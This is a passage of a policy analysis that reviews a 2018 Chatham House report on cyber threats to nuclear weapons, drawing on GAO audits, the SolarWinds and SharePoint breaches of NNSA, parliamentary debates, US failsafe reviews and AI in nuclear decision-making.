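GAO's findings strongly support Unal and Lewis's view that militaries had neglected the security of their weapons, but are less useful on nuclear weapons or suppliers. GAO named no systems, and developers may have fixed some flaws before the weapons entered service. The tests largely left out attacks through suppliers, which worried Unal and Lewis most. GAO did not look closely at contractors' facilities or microelectronics, and the tests did not cover counterfeit parts. In at least one case, a weapon used its contractor's corporate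 network, which the testers were not allowed to attack.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) examined the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that builds and maintains US warheads, largely through contractors. It found that three of the seven contractors running NNSA's sites did not believe their contracts obliged them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, although NNSA required them to do so. NNSA had also not fully adopted any of six basic practices for managing cyber risk to its factory equipment and building controls.

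NNSA agreed to all nine of GAO's recommendations but had not fully carried out any by May 2023, GAO found. GAO has since marked all nine as done, several after NNSA revised its cybersecurity rules in September 2024. Most of the changes are new plans, rules and guidance, so they don't show how well subcontractors now protect themselves.

NNSA officials gave the best available assessment of the warheads themselves in GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023). They said today's warheads generally contain little at-risk information technology because the warheads are old, but newer ones, due to enter the stockpile after 2030, may contain more. This supports Unal and Lewis's prediction that digital parts will bring new risks, though it suggests that the present danger lies more in the factories. NNSA thought its sites might have hundreds of thousands of computerised machines and control systems,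 and it had no full inventory of them. The officials' assessment of the weapons covers only warheads, and not the missiles, submarines and command networks, which are the Defense Department's responsibility.

The most important of these factories, run by Honeywell in Kansas City, Missouri, makes over 80% of the non-nuclear components for US nuclear weapons, according to NNSA. In the year to September 2025, Honeywell completed more than 500 supplier risk assessments for contractors across the weapons complex but was slow to correct computer problems that federal officials had identified, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025). NNSA also describes a test failure at the plant caused by software that skipped a required test. An attacker who altered testing software could hide a faulty part in much the same way, though nobody suggests that this failure was sabotage.

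### Break-ins since 2018

Hackers have reached NNSA's networks at least twice since the paper came out. *U.S. nuclear weapons agency hacked by suspected Russians* (Turton, Riley and Jacobs, 2020) reported in December 2020 that NNSA was among the victims of a large espionage campaign. The attackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, which customers then installed. The campaign also hit the Sandia and Los Alamos weapons laboratories, according to a *Politico* report cited in E&E News' *'This is bad.' Hacking chaos engulfs FERC, DOE, Microsoft*.

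The SolarWinds breach was a true supply-chain compromise and is the clearest support so far for Unal and Lewis's argument. But the Department of Energy's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) reported that the malware was on business networks only and had not affected essential national security functions. The department issued that statement within days, while it was still investigating.

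The 2025 intrusion began on 18 July, when hackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Cyber Daily reports that an Energy Department spokesman confirmed to BleepingComputer that the attack had affected NNSA, but said it had reached only a very small number of systems. The department told ProPublica that it knew of no sensitive or classified information compromised in the attack. The flaw was a mistake in Microsoft's product rather than the result of tampering before delivery, so secure design might have prevented it, but checking suppliers for sabotage would not have.

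CSO Online, a trade publication, reported that October that the hackers had also got into the Kansas City plant. Its article relied on an unnamed source, and the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* do not establish whether the intruders were Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals. Eberly writes in *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility* that the intruders reportedly reached office systems but not the machines that make weapons parts. Eberly points out that even unclassified technical documents could help an adversary understand how precise or reliable US weapons are. NNSA's published review of Honeywell's performance that year does not mention the break-in.

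A British case raised the same worry about subcontractors. The *Telegraph* reported in August 2024 that developers in Belarus, and one in Russia, had worked on software for Rolls-Royce Submarines, the company that supports the reactors in the Royal Navy's submarines. Rolls-Royce had hired a British firm, WM Reply, which passed some of the work abroad. The software was for a staff intranet on a business network and did not run on the submarines. A foreign intelligence service could still have used the intranet to learn who worked on the reactors.

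## What did the report recommend, and how did governments and analysts respond?

Several recommendations concern the few minutes in which a leader would decide whether to fire. Unal and Lewis want governments to build more time into that decision, make more people responsible for it and share more intelligence. They also want leaders to take part in person, instead of sending deputies, in exercises that simulate a rushed decision on doubtful information.

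They don't explain where the extra time would come from. A government can gain time only by detecting an incoming missile sooner or by being prepared to wait, perhaps until after the first warheads land. Waiting makes sense only if enough weapons and communication links would survive. Britain is already close to being able to wait, because it keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines. In *Rising nuclear risk, disarmament and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a 2019 reply to a parliamentary committee, the UK Government gave their readiness as "several days' notice to fire". Britain therefore has the extra time but not the extra people, because only the prime minister can authorise a launch.

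Requiring a second person to agree to a launch might stop a leader misled by false data. It could also delay an order that the leader was right to give, and an attacker might try to cut the second person off. Unal and Lewis don't discuss this trade-off.

The report also recommends restraint in tense periods. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Russia cancelled air force exercises and missile tests that others might have misread. Such restraint needs no treaty or new equipment, but it depends on a government knowing that its rival is nervous, and a hidden cyberattack might give it no hint of that.

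### Equipment, suppliers and scenarios

The report's main technical recommendation is redundancy, or back-up components that keep a system running when one part fails. Unal and Lewis give the example of sending orders by both digital and analogue routes, as some nuclear forces already do. The analogue route matters because two digital routes that run the same software could fail for the same reason.

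The report also recommends that defence ministries review major purchases for cybersecurity, using stress tests and simulations to judge whether components supply reliable information. Weapons complexes might need their own emergency response teams for industrial control systems, and submarines might need a cybersecurity team on every patrol. The submarine team could isolate a faulty computer when nobody ashore could help, but it might struggle to get a repair because transmitting can reveal the submarine's position. It is unclear whether any navy has adopted the idea.

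Stricter purchasing rules can drive suppliers away, a problem the paper doesn't mention. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, said that some small US suppliers had left the defence market in response to new security requirements, though he thought the problem manageable. Unal, who appeared beside him, said that, as far as she knew, the British Ministry of Defence concentrated on its largest contractors and left them to deal with the suppliers below them. If both are right, the smaller suppliers that most need checking are also the most likely to leave.

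Unal and Lewis also want planners to study scenarios with one nuclear-armed aggressor and one defender. With nine nuclear-armed states, there are 72 such scenarios, not 18, or 36 if it doesn't matter who attacks whom. Each government has only eight possible state attackers to consider. The corrected total leaves out terrorists, criminals and any third country that tries to provoke a war between two others. One of the paper's examples, an improper launch in Pakistan, needn't involve a second state.

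### Fixing flaws or keeping them

Unal and Lewis recognise that governments have a motive to ignore some of this advice. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in software used by armed forces around the world may want to keep it secret, because telling the manufacturer would get the flaw repaired for rivals as well as for its own country, and the agency would lose a way into their systems. But anyone else who finds or steals the secret can then use the flaw too. For example, after a group called Shadow Brokers leaked a tool from the US National Security Agency, North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry ransomware.

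The temptation is stronger because, in Unal and Lewis's view, attacking is generally cheaper than defending. Some people argue that breaking into foreign networks also makes a country safer, because its hackers learn about threats before they reach home. Unal told the House of Commons Defence Committee that this was "a bit controversial" in Britain. The knowledge protects the country only if someone then fixes the weakness at home, which for a commercial product often means telling the manufacturer. Unal and Lewis propose no rule for when to disclose a flaw, such as requiring disclosure if it also affects a country's own nuclear forces.

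### The British government's answers

The *Times* reported the paper in January 2018 under the headline "Cyber attack could trigger nuclear strike in error". That is the worst outcome Unal and Lewis describe, but they think a loss of confidence in the weapons is likely even in the best case. The news site Verdict compared the warning to *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager hacks into a US military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Unal and Lewis, however, consider other states the biggest threat, and mainly fear that false data will deceive a leader.

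About 14 hours after publication, the Ministry of Defence said it had "absolute confidence" in its measures to protect the deterrent and that Britain had doubled its investment in cybersecurity to £1.9 billion. Some *Times* readers were also dismissive, and one argued that the paper was probably conjecture because nobody at Chatham House could assess top-secret systems. This objection is fair for particular British weapons, and Unal and Lewis admit that little is public outside the United States. It is weaker against their general claim that complex military systems contain flaws nobody has noticed, a claim US auditors confirmed that October.

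Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, attacked the ministry's statement in the House of Lords the same month. In Hansard's *Cyber Threats* (2018), part of the official record of Parliament, he complained that every outside report met "the same bland assurances". He explained that the £1.9 billion was a 2015 commitment to cover five years of cybersecurity for every part of government, so the figure did not show how much was spent on nuclear weapons. Browne had an interest in the subject, which he declared before he spoke. He was vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, and had just helped lead its own study of the subject.

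In 2019 the Lords International Relations Committee asked the government to review how well the deterrent would withstand new technologies, especially cyberattacks, and to report its main findings to Parliament. The government replied that it invested significant resources in protection, did not comment on specific security measures, and had doubled cybersecurity investment to £1.9 billion. It didn't say whether it would carry out the review, but it accepted that new technologies might undermine a state's confidence in its deterrent and raise the chance of miscalculation, which is close to what Unal and Lewis argue. Browne welcomed this as the first official admission that cyber threats to nuclear deterrence were possible.

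Lords debated the committee's report that July, according to Hansard (2019). Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, worried that smaller suppliers could deliver equipment containing hidden malware for the new Dreadnought submarines, and said the risk was not getting proper attention. Browne wanted friendly hackers to test the whole programme. He again disputed the £1.9 billion figure, saying that by his reading of a National Audit Office report, the true figure was £1.3 billion and 37% of the money for the first two years had gone to other priorities. Baroness Goldie, answering for the government, had no figures to hand and offered to write to him.

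By March 2023 the United States had ordered an independent "failsafe review" of its safeguards against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Browne asked whether Britain would do the same. In Hansard's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023), Goldie, by then a defence minister, declined to comment on the US plans and again expressed "absolute confidence" in the British deterrent. She mentioned existing safety checks and regulation inside and outside the ministry, but would not discuss them in detail. Lord Trefgarne, from her own party, suggested such matters were better dealt with in private. Her one firm commitment was that humans would keep political control of British nuclear weapons, whatever use the armed forces made of AI.

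There are serious reasons for secrecy. A published weakness helps attackers until engineers repair it, and attackers could use even a list of systems that have passed a test to decide which ones to avoid. Deterrence also depends on rivals believing that the weapons work. Browne accepted the point about deterrence, and he didn't ask ministers to publish flaws. But governments can keep weaknesses secret and still disclose whether anyone independent has looked for them. A small group of cleared parliamentarians could also read findings that the public can't. As for "absolute confidence", Browne said of a similar promise in 2015 that he knew of no expert who would give such an assurance about anything.

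The subject came up again in 2026, when the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy said the government would benefit from "a more open public conversation about nuclear threats". The government agreed and cited strategies it had already published, £6 billion for submarine factories and closer cooperation with France, but its response did not mention the cybersecurity of the deterrent.

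### What the United States has required

Federal law requires the US Defense Department to assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) every year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2022 defence authorisation act ordered the failsafe review, which covered nuclear weapons, NC3 and the network that assesses attack warnings. The 2024 act required the department to develop a "threat-driven cyber defense construct" for NC3, presumably a defence planned around what real attackers can do. A year later Congress added a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for human action to carry out a president's order.

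These measures match much of what Unal and Lewis wanted, but the paper may not have caused them. NTI has a better claim to credit for the failsafe review. *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, a page by NTI, says that the organization worked with Congress on the requirement, that the review ended in 2024, and that Congress received a briefing. The Defense Department does not appear to have published any findings, so outsiders can't tell what the reviewers recommended or whether anyone acted on it.

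Much of the report from an earlier review, completed in 1992, is still secret, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). Dick Cheney, then defense secretary, set up the review committee in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The committee heard from experts outside government, used teams that played the attacker and considered dissenting views.

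The committee considered coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea, and there is strong evidence that the Navy then fitted them on its ballistic missile submarines, finishing in 1996 or 1997. The committee also studied devices that could destroy a weapon after launch, which would offer a last chance to stop a mistaken attack but could also give a hacker a new way to disable the missiles. Little is public about what happened to that idea or to most of the committee's advice on command and control. If the 2024 review follows the same pattern, the public may learn of its results years later, mainly through changes to equipment.

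The Defense Department's inspector general began another check in January 2026. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026), the audit aims to assess how effectively the department has reduced cyber risks to "high-risk" NC3 systems. It is unclear whether the audit has finished. The Pentagon has also started a new nuclear posture review. The previous posture review, in 2022, endorsed the failsafe review. Officials have described the new posture review mainly as a way to give the White House more "options", according to Breaking Defense (2026).

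The United States, like Britain, keeps the weaknesses of its nuclear systems secret. The difference is that Congress and the inspector general say publicly that someone is looking for them. This doesn't prove that US systems are safer, but it lets people ask what became of each review.

### How other analysts saw the danger

NTI published its own report in September 2018, eight months after Chatham House. The two projects overlapped, since NTI had convened its study group in 2016. Browne chaired the group with Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator. Its members included retired military leaders and officials, with the kind of inside experience that Unal and Lewis hoped future researchers would draw on through interviews.

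The group reached similar conclusions after working through four scenarios. It found that cyber threats raised the risk of unauthorised use and of a launch on a false warning, and could weaken confidence in the deterrent. NTI's *New Report Finds Nuclear Weapons and Related Systems Increasingly Vulnerable to Cyberattack* lists its recommendations, which also include more decision time and more resilient communications, but not Unal and Lewis's proposals for leaders to attend exercises and for more people to share the launch decision. NTI went further in calling for talks with Russia and for norms to restrict the use of cyber weapons against nuclear systems. Such norms would address the conflict between fixing flaws and keeping them to exploit, at least for nuclear targets, but they would be hard to enforce because a state that broke them would hide the fact.

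Other writers have mostly used the paper as one warning among several, as Schneider did in 2026. James Lewis was more sceptical in his 2020 evidence to MPs, although he was discussing cyber operations generally and didn't mention the paper. He thought the fear of inadvertent escalation was "overrated" because more than 20 years of such operations had never led to it.

That record is reassuring about ordinary hacking, but it doesn't rule out a rare disaster. If the chance of inadvertent escalation had been 14% every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 20 years without it (0.86²⁰). A yearly risk much above 14% is therefore unlikely, but 20 years is too short to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.01%. Most of those operations also probably had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Lewis himself called interference with another state's nuclear weapon "very dangerous", and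 he thought the main problem was that an attacker could make commanders and political leaders unsure of their information. He and Unal largely agreed on this.

### Failsafe reviews, AI and hotlines

NTI has since tried to persuade other nuclear-armed states to hold failsafe reviews. In *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, Andreasen (2024) called global failsafe the best way to reduce the risk of nuclear blunders, a risk he thought cyber weapons and AI were increasing. Each government can review its own weapons without negotiating with anyone, which matters more now that negotiation is going badly. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no replacement (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). But a review held in secret gives other countries little evidence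 that anything has improved.

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams of NTI argued for a new kind of review that takes account of AI. Governments usually promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person makes the final decision. Williams considers this promise insufficient because AI may already have analysed the intelligence, interpreted the warning and set out the options before the person decides, or may have sped up events so much that the person has to rely on it. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them properly, but she doubts that either assumption is safe with AI. She says that AI has begun to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise, but the conflicts she mentions, in Ukraine and Iran, are conventional.

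Williams also thinks that the people building advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI. Murphy reached a similar view in *Two Black Boxes*, after a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with a training programme on AI and nuclear policy.

China is the hardest test of whether failsafe reviews can spread. On 9 and 10 November 2026, former US officials and NTI staff met Chinese experts and former officials in Beijing for the third such dialogue on the subject. They worked on shared principles for the reviews and compared views on AI, according to NTI (2026). Everyone took part in a personal capacity, so the talks did not commit either government.

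After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel resembles the hotlines that Unal and Lewis recommended, but they wanted direct links for cyber incidents during a crisis, which a channel for AI incidents may not provide. The Kirkpatrick committee had already suggested crisis communications among several countries in 1992. The Institute for Security and Technology, the US non-profit where Murphy works, has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient global system of this kind.

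A hotline would help most when both sides suspect that someone has tampered with their systems and want to compare what they know. It would help less against a convincing false warning. If a leader called to ask whether missiles were on their way, the other government would say no whether or not it had launched them, so the leader would still have to check the answer against sensors and other intelligence in the time remaining.
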